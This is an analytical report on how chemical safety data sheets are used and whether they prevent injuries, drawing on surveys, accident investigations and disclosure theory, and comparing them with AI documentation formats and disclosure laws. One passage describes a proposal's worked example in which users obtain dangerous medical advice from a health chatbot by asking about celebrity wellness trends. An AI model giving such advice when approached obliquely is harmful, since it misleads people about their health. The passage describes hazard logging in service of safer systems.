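Workers can read a safety data sheet only if their employer has obtained it. *Use of Material Safety Data Sheets at Workplaces Handling Harmful Substances* (Seki, Takehara and colleagues, 2001) reports a survey of workplaces in the Japanese prefecture of Okayama in October 1999, a few months before a new law required suppliers to issue sheets. The researchers sent out 1,241 questionnaires and received 569 answers, of which 422 remained after they excluded chemical producers and workplaces that used no hazardous chemicals. The person responsible for chemicals at each workplace filled in the questionnaire, so the answers do not come from ordinary workers.

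Of the workplaces, 37.4% did not ask for a sheet when they obtained a chemical, and 59.4% neither posted nor kept sheets. The usual reason, given by 72% of the workplaces without sheets, was that they did not know they were supposed to have them, although this had been in government guidelines since 1992. Seven admitted that they kept no sheets because the sheets would make employees uneasy.

| People at the workplace | Neither posted nor kept sheets | Unsatisfactory because hard to understand | Unsatisfactory because too little content |
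|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 70.7% | 52.8% | 13.9% |
| 50 to 499 | 52.9% | 50.8% | 9.2% |
| 500 or more | 27.6% | 25.0% | 32.1% |

Small and medium workplaces mostly wanted easier sheets, while large workplaces were more likely to want fuller ones. Only 28 large workplaces gave an opinion, but the differences between them and the rest are too large to be explained by chance. A supplier who rewrote the sheet to satisfy one group would probably displease the other.

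Respondents also said which of eight technical terms they understood. Nearly 90% claimed to understand "carcinogenicity", but only 44.8% said the same of "mutagenicity" and 41.2% of "sensitization". The respondents were the people in charge of chemicals and were rating themselves, so ordinary workers would probably have done worse on a real test.

The United States had required sheets for longer, but many employers there also knew little about the rule. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, received 1,120 survey responses from employers in construction, manufacturing and personal services. According to OSHA, the GAO's 1991 report found that 52% of employers were not complying with the Hazard Communication Standard and that many small employers had barely heard of it. OSHA had extended the standard beyond manufacturing only four years earlier.

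More workplaces have probably obtained data sheets since then, but having a sheet on file may not change what a workplace does. In the HSA's *2012 Survey of Chemical Usage in Irish Workplaces*, most companies said they used data sheets, but only 43% completed risk assessments, in which employers apply the information to their own work, and 26% kept no details of their chemicals.

### How workers learn about the dangers

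Chromium platers dip metal parts in baths of chromic acid. In *Workers' understanding of chemical risks*, Sadhra, Petts and colleagues (2002) interviewed 21 platers in the English West Midlands. They then surveyed 84 platers by questionnaire to find out how common the beliefs from the interviews were, and compared the answers with those of health and safety experts.

The platers learned most of their working practices from workmates and knew the short-term dangers well from experience, but their knowledge of long-term effects was incomplete. Chromic acid burns skin straight away, but the lung cancer it can cause takes years to develop, so platers are unlikely to learn about it on the job. The sheet matters most for this kind of hazard, but in comprehension tests workers have found delayed health effects the hardest to understand.

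Boelhouwer and colleagues report that 92% of the experts thought data sheets were too complex for platers, but only 32% of the platers agreed. The experts may have underestimated the platers. However, Sadhra and colleagues found that a significant minority of platers misunderstood key technical terms in the sheets, and those who rely on workmates for information may never have read a sheet closely enough to find it difficult. The platers also had trouble describing the chemicals' effects. Sadhra and colleagues warn against treating this as ignorance, and their warning is a reason to be cautious about any test that relies on written answers.

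Hambach and colleagues heard similar accounts from seven focus groups of blue-collar workers for *Workers’ Perception of Chemical Risks*. The workers found formal sources of information hard to understand, rarely consulted them, and preferred informal ones. Many did not trust their company's safety advisers. One told the researchers it was better to "ask those people who are actually doing the job", according to EHS Today's *Chemical Workers Perceive High Risk of Safety Threats*. Unlike the platers, these workers worried about long-term harm but were resigned to it.

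*Risk perception, barriers, and working safely with silica dust in construction* describes a study by Pettersson-Strömbäck and colleagues that compared plastics industry workers' beliefs about their exposure with exposure data. The workers estimated their exposure from the tasks they were doing and generally underestimated it.

A sheet does little to correct such guesses, because the supplier does not know what task the chemical will be used for. Cox, Niewöhner and colleagues (2003), in *The Use of Mental Models in Chemical Risk Protection*, studied two such cases, the dry-cleaning solvent perchloroethylene and the rosin-based flux that electronics workers use in soldering. They diagrammed what experts believed about each chemical and compared the diagrams with what users said in open-ended interviews. They wanted to find out what knowledge users lacked before writing anything for them.

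In the second phase, Niewöhner, Cox and colleagues (*Evaluating the Efficacy of a Mental Models Approach*, 2004) used questionnaires, interviews and discussion groups to test alternative content for the data sheets on people in British firms with fewer than 25 employees. General information about the chemical meant little to most of them. They thought about the chemical in terms of particular jobs and how each job brought them into contact with it. Niewöhner and colleagues concluded that their method helped in designing relevant messages, but doubted whether such communication could work in small businesses at all.

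The EU's exposure scenarios, which suppliers attach to some sheets, are meant to link the sheets to the task. Chemical industry research described in *The role of European chemical manufacturing companies in promoting effective communication* found that the advice often does not reach the people it is for. Most of these people use mixtures, for which the law does not require a scenario. Users of single substances often find the scenarios too long and generic because suppliers write them to cover as many workplaces as possible.

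### Recent surveys

Managers appear to depend on the sheets more than workers do. *Occupational exposure limits and REACH requirements in workplace risk management* (Taxell, Koponen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 323 responses from company safety managers in Finland, Latvia, Norway and Slovenia, who were surveyed between October 2023 and April 2024. In all four countries, the managers named data sheets and chemical suppliers as their most important sources of information on changes to exposure limits and on REACH restrictions.

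Inspectors have often found problems with the exposure limits in data sheets, so a manager who relies on a sheet may unknowingly use the wrong limit.

Of these managers, 31% said their companies had not yet considered whether they complied with exposure limits. The true figure is probably higher, because in three of the countries only 10 to 16% of those invited took part, and those who did were probably more interested in chemical safety than most. Taxell and colleagues interviewed inspectors and other experts, who said that small companies knew the least.

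In *Young workers' perceptions about occupational carcinogens*, 63.5% of respondents agreed that they were informed about the hazards in their workplace, but 42.3% disagreed or answered "neutral" on whether hazard information was accessible to them. The survey covered offices and shops as well as more dangerous workplaces. In *Essential Safety Sheet in University Hospital and Healthcare Laboratories*, Kwon, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave an awareness questionnaire to 80 laboratory staff who regularly handled chemicals at eight South Korean university hospitals. Only 43 (53.8%) reached the threshold for high awareness of data sheets.

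Kwon and colleagues also report that formal safety training was associated with lower awareness. The odds of a high score among trained staff were 0.58 times those among untrained staff (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99). But this interval is too narrow for a sample of 35 trained and 45 untrained people. The standard error of the log odds ratio must be at least √(4/35 + 4/45), or about 0.45, which gives an interval at least as wide as 0.24 to 1.40. The survey is therefore not evidence that training either harmed or helped awareness.

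### Is the sheet meant for workers?

Reviews such as Nicol's judge the data sheet by how well it informs workers, and by that standard it does badly. OSHA replied in 2004 that this was the wrong standard because the sheet is mainly a reference for specialists.

OSHA's best evidence is about employers, almost 30% of whom said in the GAO survey that they had replaced a hazardous chemical with a less hazardous one because of information on a data sheet. OSHA considers such substitutions one of the most important uses of the sheets because they prevent the exposure altogether. A worker can benefit from them without seeing the sheet. More than 56% of employers also reported a great or very great improvement in the availability of hazard information and in management's awareness of hazards.

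Employers reported these substitutions themselves, and nobody checked whether the substitutes were safer. But even if the true share were half as large, comprehension tests on workers would miss a considerable benefit. An AI hazard sheet could also lead companies to buy a safer system, so its designers should test it on the people who choose systems as well as those who use them.

OSHA's argument is weakest where nobody in the company can read the reference work. Large companies may employ an industrial hygienist, but in Okayama's smaller workplaces, about half of the people responsible for chemicals found the sheets too hard. For *Reducing Waste in Healthcare through Occupational Safety and Health Measures*, Wang, Chang and Liao (2021) interviewed 15 labour inspectors and 25 business executives about Taiwanese manufacturers with 50 to 99 workers, and reported that the person handling safety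 was often an office administrator, an accountant or a machine operator.

Specialists also have complaints. *SDS 2018 Survey Q12 Data* (DCHAS, 2018) collects comments from a survey by an American Chemical Society division. One respondent called the new format more consistent but "still not intuitive to readers", and wanted sheets to show where a category falls on its scale, such as "cat 3 out of 4", and to make clear that "no data available" does not mean safe. This is only one comment, but both changes would be easy to make.

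It is also uncertain how well the label and training make up for a sheet that workers can't follow. The inspectors and executives in Taiwan said most workers did not understand hazard labels, but this was an opinion, not a test result, and the few workers in Boelhouwer's label experiment did well. In the hospital survey reported in *Comparison of Health Complaints, Occupational Risks, and Occupational Health Practices*, trained staff recognised more symbols, so training seems to help with those at least.

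But the sheets can make training harder. OSHA was relying on small employers to explain the sheets to their workers, and almost 80% of those who complied with the US standard told the GAO that they had some difficulty with training. They cited complex data sheets as one of the main problems, along with a lack of expertise.

### The proposal for a second, simpler sheet

One way to serve both audiences would be to write two documents. An advisory group considered this in 1995 and 1996, when OSHA asked it how to improve hazard communication. The group included unions, state regulators, the chemical industry, and large and small businesses. It held hearings and found that some participants, mainly small businesses, wanted a two-page sheet that was easy to understand. The group thought this would have to be an additional document, because the full sheet also served purposes outside OSHA's rule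 and could not simply be cut. Few participants wanted an additional document.

A natural objection to a second document for each product was the paperwork, which OSHA had asked the group to find ways to reduce. Companies still kept many of their sheets on paper. Half of the large employers in the GAO survey had at least 250 sheets, so those employers would have had at least 500 documents to file and keep up to date. The hearings recorded what people wanted but did not test whether a short sheet would work better. Phillips's trial, in which the short card came first, was not published until 1997.

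When OSHA rejected two sheets in 2004, it also pointed to the order of the 16 sections, which is meant to put urgent information first. Kwon and colleagues asked 15 experts which sections matter most in a laboratory emergency. The experts chose sections 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, which cover hazards, first aid, fire-fighting, spills and protective equipment. So OSHA was largely right about where the important material is.

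The researchers put this material on a single page and randomly assigned 40 of the laboratory staff to the short sheet and 40 to the full one. Each person responded to an imagined emergency, such as an acid spill on the bench.

| | One-page sheet | Full data sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Responded correctly | 34 of 40 (85%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Average time to find the first correct action | 15.2 seconds | 27.7 seconds |
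| Knew whom to alert and how | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in correct responses, calculated from the counts, is roughly 6 to 44 percentage points, so the short sheet probably helped, but the size of the effect is unclear. The difference in knowing whom to alert was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers expect smaller effects in a real emergency. They also report 36.2% fewer incidents in laboratories that adopted the short sheet, but this figure needs replication because it comes from only four such laboratories and four comparison laboratories.

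The trial weakens the argument that a good section order makes a short sheet unnecessary. It doesn't show that suppliers should write a short sheet for every product, because the ones in the trial were designed for one kind of workplace and a few urgent tasks. They also left out long-term health effects, except any mentioned under hazards, and workers are unlikely to learn about those effects from experience.

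The objection that a summary would double the paperwork is also weaker now that suppliers generate sheets with software, which could fill in a summary page from the same data. Mismatches between EU data sheets and poison centre notifications show that keeping the summary and the full sheet consistent would still take some care. A regulator designing an AI hazard sheet could avoid much of this trouble by making the summary the first page of the sheet and taking every statement on it from the later sections.

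A more user-friendly format may still not change what workers do. *Effective communication of chemical hazard and risk information* describes a comparison of multimedia data sheets with conventional ones, both shown on a computer. The researchers measured workers' exposure to the chemicals before and afterwards, as well as their knowledge and attitudes. Workers' use of protective equipment and control measures changed little with either type of sheet.

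## Accident reports and the effect on injuries

Unlike surveys of whether people consult data sheets, accident investigations sometimes show what happens when people rely on one that is wrong or incomplete. Nine people died across three American cases from the 1990s in which people had data sheets or followed standard advice taken from them.

### Napp Technologies: a hazard of the mixture

Napp Technologies, a drug manufacturer in Lodi, New Jersey, also mixed chemicals for other companies. In April 1995 it was blending a powder for Technic, a Rhode Island company that sold it for recovering gold from solutions. The batch contained 5,400 pounds of sodium hydrosulfite, 1,800 pounds of aluminium powder and 900 pounds of potassium carbonate. Technic supplied data sheets for the ingredients and for the finished blend, and their advice on water conflicted:

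- Sodium hydrosulfite: flood a hot or smoking container with water.
- Aluminium powder: avoid water when fighting a fire.
- The finished blend: put out a fire with a water spray.

The advice for each ingredient makes sense on its own, because enough water cools sodium hydrosulfite until it stops decomposing, while water on aluminium powder produces heat and hydrogen. But in the mixture, a small amount of water could start the hydrosulfite decomposing, and the heat could then set off the aluminium. The blend's sheet recommended flooding but did not give the amount of water needed.

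The mixing should have taken less than an hour, but workers had trouble adding a liquid ingredient and it took nearly 24. The powder began to bubble, smoke and smell of rotten eggs. Napp evacuated the plant, then sent workers back in to empty the blender. After looking at the blend's safety data sheet, staff laid out fire hoses but didn't fill them, so that no water could escape by accident. The powder ignited during the unloading, and five workers died.

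Nobody had used the hoses, so the conflicting advice on water probably did not cause the explosion. A more important mistake came earlier, when four managers separately reviewed the job, mainly from the data sheets. They learned that the ingredients reacted with water and took precautions against water. But the blender had a water-cooled seal and a jacket filled with water and glycol, and its manufacturer said it was not designed for water-reactive materials. The sheet for the blend was also written for a package of no more than one 55-gallon drum, but Napp was mixing about 8,100 pounds.

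Suppliers cannot be expected to describe every customer's blending equipment in their safety data sheets, so the joint investigation by the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA faulted Napp for relying on the sheets instead of analysing its own process. It also criticised Napp's procedures and training, and the poor communication between the two companies. OSHA's rule may have encouraged the mistake, because it allowed companies to use the ingredients' sheets as the sheet for a mixture. In 1996 OSHA warned employers that sheets for raw materials may not cover the hazards of mixing them.

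A company that connects an AI model to its own email and payment systems is in a similar position to Napp, because the developer can describe the model but only the company can test the model together with those systems.

### Bartlo Packaging: a missing warning

Bartlo Packaging, in West Helena, Arkansas, repackaged bulk pesticides, including azinphos methyl, an insecticide supplied by MicroFlow. On its data sheet, MicroFlow rated the product 0 for both flammability and reactivity, the lowest possible score. MicroFlow advised keeping the product away from heat but gave no decomposition temperature and no explosion warning.

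Bayer sold a similar product, which it rated 2 on both scales and described as unstable at sustained temperatures above 38°C. Bartlo noticed the difference and wrote to MicroFlow in January 1996, explaining that it had little experience with reactive materials and had to "depend on our customers to inform us of any problems".

The companies met and agreed on a system for flooding the packing hopper with water. MicroFlow then sent a memo saying the product would start to smoulder at about 170°F (77°C), which it called consistent with the 167°F on its data sheet. The sheet it had given Bartlo contained no such figure. MicroFlow also said it was looking for a sample of Bayer's product to test and would pass on any findings. Bartlo had heard nothing more by the time of the accident 15 months later.

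On 8 May 1997, workers stacked newly delivered sacks of the insecticide in a warehouse with a hot compressor pipe running along one wall. Bartlo believed the pipe's surface was about 63°C, but investigators estimated it could have exceeded 149°C. They concluded that a sack touching or close to the pipe had most likely decomposed and given off flammable vapour.

MicroFlow had tested the product's stability by storing 2.5-pound samples at about 20°C for a year, but it shipped the product in sacks of about 1,600 pounds. A large sack traps heat, so the product inside can start to decompose at a temperature that would be safe for a small sample. The investigators estimated from their own tests that the safe storage temperature for a full sack was 26°C. The temperature in the area reached 28°C that day.

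Bartlo evacuated the building and gave the fire department its data sheets. The fire chief asked whether there was a danger of explosion, and Bartlo's president said there was none. Firefighters were still reviewing the sheets when the vapour exploded. A wall collapsed on four of their colleagues, and three of them died.

The sheet was only part of the problem. Bartlo had put the sacks near a heat source despite the sheet's warning, and the firefighters also had a federal guidebook warning that containers could explode violently in a fire. But the EPA/OSHA report on Bartlo discusses the sheet's omission among the root causes and contributing factors, and attributes it to MicroFlow's inadequate testing. Nobody was left in the building to rescue, so a clear warning would probably have kept the firefighters further away.

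Bartlo compared two suppliers' sheets and asked about the difference, as a careful customer should, but it depended on the supplier for the answer. A regulator could improve on this for AI hazard sheets by accepting such queries itself and giving the developer a deadline to reply.

### Dimethylmercury: advice that nobody had tested

In August 1996 Karen Wetterhahn, a chemistry professor at Dartmouth College, spilled at least one drop of dimethylmercury on her disposable latex gloves. She was working under a fume hood and took the gloves off promptly. About five months later she began to lose her balance, speech, sight and hearing. She died in June 1997.

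Blayney, Winn and Nierenberg (1997), in *Handling dimethylmercury*, estimated that Karen Wetterhahn spilled 0.1 to 0.5 millilitres of dimethylmercury. Absorbing less than 0.1 millilitres is enough to cause severe poisoning. Her blood contained 80 times the usual toxic threshold of mercury. Later tests showed that dimethylmercury penetrates disposable latex gloves in 15 seconds or less.

OSHA wrote in 2004 that the data sheet had recommended latex gloves, but this appears to be imprecise. Sigmann (2022), in *OSHA materials on Karen Wetterhahn's mercury exposure*, a thread on a chemical safety mailing list, quotes a magazine article on the three sheets that were available:

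| Company | Gloves recommended |
|---|---|
| Alfa Aesar, which sold Wetterhahn the chemical | "Rubber gloves" |
| Organometallics, which manufactured it | Neoprene |
| Sigma Aldrich, another supplier | "Chemically impervious gloves" |

Wetterhahn's gloves were consistent with her supplier's advice, since latex is a kind of rubber. According to the article in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, she chose thin disposable gloves because they let her handle things precisely. The college's safety director said nobody had tested any protective glove against dimethylmercury.

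The more specific advice to wear neoprene gloves would not have helped either. *Dimethylmercury* (Witt, 1998), an OSHA bulletin, reports that the chemical also passes through neoprene almost instantly. A laminated plastic glove resisted it for at least four hours. The safety director said that "chemically impervious gloves" do not exist.

Inspectors often criticise sheets that don't name a glove material, but in this case a supplier could have named one and still given useless advice. Readers can't tell a tested recommendation from a guess unless the supplier includes the test result, such as how long the glove resists the chemical. An AI hazard sheet could have the same weakness if it recommended human review of a system's output without saying whether anyone had checked that reviewers catch errors.

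OSHA penalized the employer, not the suppliers. Chemistry World's *Looking back at how the death of Karen Wetterhahn changed lab safety* reports that it fined Dartmouth $9,000, particularly for giving too little warning about latex gloves. The advice on data sheets has since improved. In the same mailing-list thread, Cimis (2022) quotes a current sheet that specifies laminated gloves under neoprene or nitrile ones, and attributes the change to Wetterhahn's death.

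### What the Chemical Safety Board found

The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, has investigated chemical accidents since 1998. OSHA reviewed the board's reports through 2003 and noted that none specifically named an inaccurate data sheet as a root or contributing cause. But five of them describe sheets that were wrong or lacked an important warning.

| Company | Problem with the sheet | What the board found | Outcome |
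|---|---|---|---|
| Morton International, New Jersey | Reactivity of 0 and a boiling point of 100°C for a dye | Reactivity of 1 and a boiling point of about 330°C | Nine injured |
| Bethlehem Steel, Indiana | No mention that a liquid from coke oven gas could burn | A sample had a flash point of about −2°C | Two dead, four injured |
| BP Amoco Polymers, Georgia | No warning about large masses of molten plastic | Decomposing waste had built up pressure in a tank | Three dead |
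| Motiva Enterprises, Delaware | Used sulphuric acid described as not combustible | Flammable vapour from the tank had ignited | One dead, eight injured |
| First Chemical, Mississippi | Too little warning that a chemical became unstable when heated | The chemical had overheated in a distillation column | Explosion threw debris off the site |

OSHA's statement is accurate, but it may understate the sheets' importance. The sheet errors at Morton reportedly made no difference to the accident. But at Bethlehem Steel, most of the workers interviewed did not think the gas posed a fire risk, and nobody had considered flammability when planning the job. A correct sheet might have changed that plan. Whether a bad sheet counts as a "cause" also depends on how investigators use the word, and OSHA's joint investigation of Bartlo listed a bad sheet among the causes and contributing factors.

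In at least four of the five cases, the company that had the accident had also written the material's data sheet, so the warning was not lost between supplier and customer. The company had either failed to recognise the hazard or failed to write it down. Similarly, an AI developer can only list the hazards it has found.

Other reports show that a good sheet is not enough to protect workers. At Georgia-Pacific's mill in Alabama, a chemical drained into a sewer, met acid and released hydrogen sulphide, which killed two contractors. The manufacturer's sheet covered this reaction and advised keeping large spills out of drains, but the contractors did not have enough training to understand the danger. Three workers died in a fire at BLSR Operating in Texas, where the truck drivers had never received the required sheet.

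The board later put more emphasis on data sheets. In its 2004 report on a dust explosion that killed six workers at West Pharmaceutical Services in North Carolina, it listed the company's system for reviewing data sheets among the root causes. The system had failed to identify the dust as combustible. This finding concerns how the company used the sheets, not whether they were accurate.

In a 2006 study of combustible dust, the board examined 140 data sheets for powders known to be combustible and found that 41% did not warn of an explosion. Suppliers can easily leave out the dust hazard because they may sell a material as harmless pellets that the customer then grinds into powder.

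### Do data sheets reduce injuries?

Accident reports cannot show whether data sheets save lives overall, because they leave out the accidents that data sheets prevented. They also focus on sudden disasters, while many chemicals cause harm slowly.

When OSHA adopted the GHS format in 2012, it estimated that the change would prevent 43 deaths and more than 500 injuries and illnesses a year. It got these figures by assuming that the revised rule would add 1% to the benefits it had already predicted for the original Hazard Communication Standard, not by counting injuries in workplaces with old and new sheets. The figure of 43 deaths therefore implies an earlier forecast that the original rule would prevent about 4,300 a year.

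The estimate depends heavily on the 1% assumption. At 0.1%, the revised rule would prevent about four deaths a year, and at 5% about 215. A small improvement is plausible, since standard phrases and headings should help some readers. But the comprehension tests give no basis for choosing 1% over 0.1% or 5%.

A direct test of a rule would compare injury rates before and after it took effect, but OSHA's 2004 review describes no such comparison. Its evidence of benefit comes mainly from the GAO's survey of employers. Of those complying with the rule, 45% thought it had a positive effect on employees and 9% thought the effect was negative. These are opinions, and employers who had already paid for compliance may have wanted to believe it was worthwhile.

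An effect as small as the one OSHA assumed would be almost impossible to see in injury statistics. If a rule reduced chemical injuries by 1% and nothing else changed from one year to the next, researchers would still need about 157,000 recorded injuries in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, because injury counts vary randomly. In practice, other things do change, including the number of people at work and the chemicals they use.

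The original rule was more likely to have a visible effect. Manufacturers had to comply in 1986, but OSHA did not extend the rule to other employers until 1987, so researchers could compare injury trends in the two groups. The gap was short, though, and some employers were already using data sheets voluntarily.

Such a study would still have two weaknesses. Training might make workers more likely to recognise and report a chemical injury, so recorded injuries could rise even as the workplace became safer. Cancers would also take decades to appear. AI regulators could make hazard sheets easier to evaluate by introducing them in some industries a few years before others and recording incidents in both groups from the start.

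### Two theories of mandatory disclosure

Without good data on injuries, the case for data sheets depends partly on whether requiring companies to disclose information works in general, which scholars disagree about.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure works when the information becomes part of decisions people already make. People must receive it at the right time and in a form they can use, and it must change what they choose. The organisation disclosing it must then notice the change and respond. For example, diners see the hygiene grade in a restaurant's window as they decide where to eat, so a restaurant with a poor grade has a reason to clean its kitchen.

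On this theory, data sheets should work best in purchasing. A buyer comparing two solvents can pick the less toxic one, as many employers in the GAO survey said they had done, and the other supplier loses a sale. The sheets should do less for a worker who has to use a solvent someone else chose. A regulator who accepts the theory would make sure buyers see the sheet before they order, not only when the first shipment arrives.

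The accidents at Napp and Bartlo suggest that having data sheets in time for a decision isn't sufficient. Napp's managers used data sheets to decide whether to accept the job, and Bartlo compared two suppliers' sheets before it began repackaging. In both cases, the information was incomplete or did not answer the question that mattered.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandatory disclosure mostly fails because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must require the right information, companies must provide it properly, and people must read it, understand it and use it well. People also receive far more disclosures than they could study. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler forms would solve the problem, because the subjects themselves are complicated, and they think advice from someone knowledgeable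 often helps people more.

This describes many workers' experience of data sheets fairly well, including that of the platers who learned their jobs from workmates. It implies that regulators should not expect much from rewriting the sheets. They would do better to limit exposures directly or make sure every small company can consult an industrial hygienist.

But Ben-Shahar and Schneider draw heavily on consumer disclosures, such as loan documents and website terms. Their theory probably underestimates the value of safety data sheets to companies, because a chemical buyer makes similar decisions repeatedly and may employ specialists to read the sheets. Somebody also has to write the information down before any specialist can give advice based on it.

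Researchers could test the two theories on purchasing without waiting for injury data. When regulators move a chemical into a more severe hazard category, its data sheet changes while the chemical stays the same. If buyers then replace it faster than they replace similar chemicals that were not reclassified, the information is probably affecting their decisions. The comparison would have to exclude chemicals that regulators restricted at the same time, because buyers would have another reason to avoid those.

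## What AI documentation exists and how complete it is

AI developers already disclose a lot about their products, mostly voluntarily and in their own formats. They write some documents for other engineers, some for regulators and a few for the public, but hardly any for workers whose employer has just introduced an AI system.

### From datasheets to system cards

Datasheets for datasets, the oldest of the common formats, cover only data. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed them in 2018, taking the name from the sheets that come with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they collected it, what it contains, how they gathered it and who will maintain it. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) calls these questions a de facto standard.

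Margaret Mitchell and colleagues then introduced the model card, a short document that describes a trained model's intended uses, test results and limits. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor performance for some groups. Model cards became the usual format on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing AI models.

IBM researchers proposed FactSheets at about the same time, borrowing from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard. FactSheets cover what a model card covers and add safety, security and the origin of the components. They are the early format closest to the chemical data sheet, because a supplier makes formal statements to a customer.

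A system card describes a whole product, meaning the model and the filters, databases and interface around it. Meta developed the idea in 2022. The wider scope matters because some failures start outside the model. For example, if an assistant searches a company's files, badly set permissions may expose more private data than any flaw in the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) observes that most published system cards still concentrate on the model and leave out the other parts of the product.

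The term "system card" now covers two very different kinds of document. Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank posts and make recommendations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's are long technical reports on safety tests, published with a new model. Microsoft calls its equivalent a Transparency Note, and Google prefers model cards.

### The Hazard-Aware System Card and TechOps

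In September 2025 Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, proposed the Hazard-Aware System Card. It is the published design that comes nearest to an AI hazard sheet, and it has three essential parts:

- a blueprint of the system, with its components, data flows, model versions and intended scope
- a log of hazards that the developer found before release, with a probability for each and the safeguard meant to contain it
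- a record of the security and safety problems that the developer has fixed

Each hazard gets a number, such as ASH-2025-0023, where ASH stands for "AI Safety Hazard" and 0023 is a running number for the year. In the proposal's worked example, users of a health chatbot find they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer logs the problem as ASH-2025-0142, makes a filter more sensitive to celebrity names, and sets the chatbot to refer such questions to a medical professional. It then publishes version 1.3 of the card, with an entry listing the hazard and the parts of the system that changed.

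These numbers look like the codes for chemical hazard statements, but each one, such as ASH-2025-0142, identifies a single flaw that one developer found. The chemical code H301 means the same thing on every supplier's sheet, whereas a second AI developer with the same flaw would give it another number. The number also doesn't show how severe the flaw is. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would prefer a central body to assign the numbers, as one already does for software security flaws. Without one, they propose that developers number their own hazards, and they acknowledge that this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion.

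The probability scores are also hard to compare. The proposal defines the score as the chance that the hazard occurs given an input, because the developer does not know how a customer will use the system. But a chatbot that fails on one in a thousand ordinary questions may fail on half of those from someone trying to trick it. Two developers could honestly report very different figures for equally hazardous systems unless they used the same test questions.

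The proposal lets the supplier decide how much information to include in the card. It also recommends describing hazards publicly in general terms and sharing the exact prompts that trigger them only with trusted recipients. This resembles the trade-secret rule for chemicals, which lets suppliers withhold an ingredient's name but not its hazards.

Its best idea may be to have software generate the card in machine-readable form whenever the developer builds a new version of the system. A customer's software could then block the installation of any version with an unresolved hazard. Automation could reduce the kind of mismatches that ECHA found between chemical companies' separate documents for the same product, but it can't find hazards that nobody has looked for.

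TechOps has the narrower aim of helping companies prove that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Lucaj and colleagues wrote three templates, for data, models and applications, so that each team documents only its own part and refers to the others' documents for the rest. Every finished version stays unaltered, so an investigator can reconstruct what the developer knew at the time of an accident.

The team tested the templates on a dataset of skin tones, a model that finds human silhouettes in photographs, and a system that monitors construction sites for safety. Developers, engineers, lawyers, managers and non-technical product specialists gave feedback on the drafts. Construction workers aren't listed among them, though they would be most at risk if the monitoring system failed.

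### What the law requires in December 2026

The AI Act contains the most detailed duties, but many of them do not apply yet. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes software for recruiting and managing workers, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

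| Document | Who receives it | Fixed headings | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU instructions for use, high-risk AI | Deployers | No | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU technical documentation, high-risk AI | Authorities and certification bodies | No, except on a planned form for smaller companies | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU documentation of general-purpose models | Companies building on the model; authorities on request | Yes, for developers that use the voluntary form | 2 August 2025 |
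| California's SB 53 reports | The public | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act disclosures | The public | No | 1 January 2027 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives two dates for high-risk systems. The earlier date covers listed uses such as recruitment, and the later covers AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

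The instructions for use will be the closest EU equivalent of a data sheet for employers. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires them to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The developer must include at least the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, safety or rights, and the measures for human oversight. Those circumstances include foreseeable misuse, so the instructions will cover risk in more depth than a chemical data sheet does. But the article prescribes no headings or order for the instructions, which go to the employer, and it doesn't mention the employees who will work with the system.

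The technical documentation is a much larger file for inspectors. *Annex IV*, as published by the European Commission, lists nine items, including the system's design, its training data, the risk management system and test reports signed by the people responsible. *Article 11* of the same text requires the Commission to produce a simplified form for small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger ones. Companies that choose the simplified option must use this form, so the EU may get more uniform documents from small developers than from large ones.

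For most listed uses, including recruitment, developers assess their own systems, much as suppliers classify their own chemicals, and authorities can inspect the systems afterwards. Technical standards could set a common layout, and a company that follows an official EU standard can presume it complies with the duties the standard covers. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management. If none of the others sets headings for the instructions, developers will be as free to choose a layout as American chemical suppliers were in 1983.

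*Article 53* already requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation and supply it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. *Annex XII* lists the information they must give companies that build products on their models.

The EU's voluntary code of practice combines these duties in a *Model Documentation Form*. A cross beside each item shows whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or the companies building on the model. The companies should get their items without asking, while the authorities have to request theirs. Like a data sheet, the form has fixed headings and passes information from a supplier to its business customers. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists eight headings, which cover general information, model properties, distribution and licences, use,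 the training process, data, computing resources and energy. None of them is for hazards. The EU code deals with severe risks in a separate chapter, which applies only to the most capable models.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a report with each new model. The largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers can include the report's information in a system card or model card, and they choose the layout. The state's attorney general can sue over violations, but the law doesn't require anyone to check the reports before publication. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required audits and created a regulatory board, but the governor vetoed it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls what remains "disclosure of intentions".

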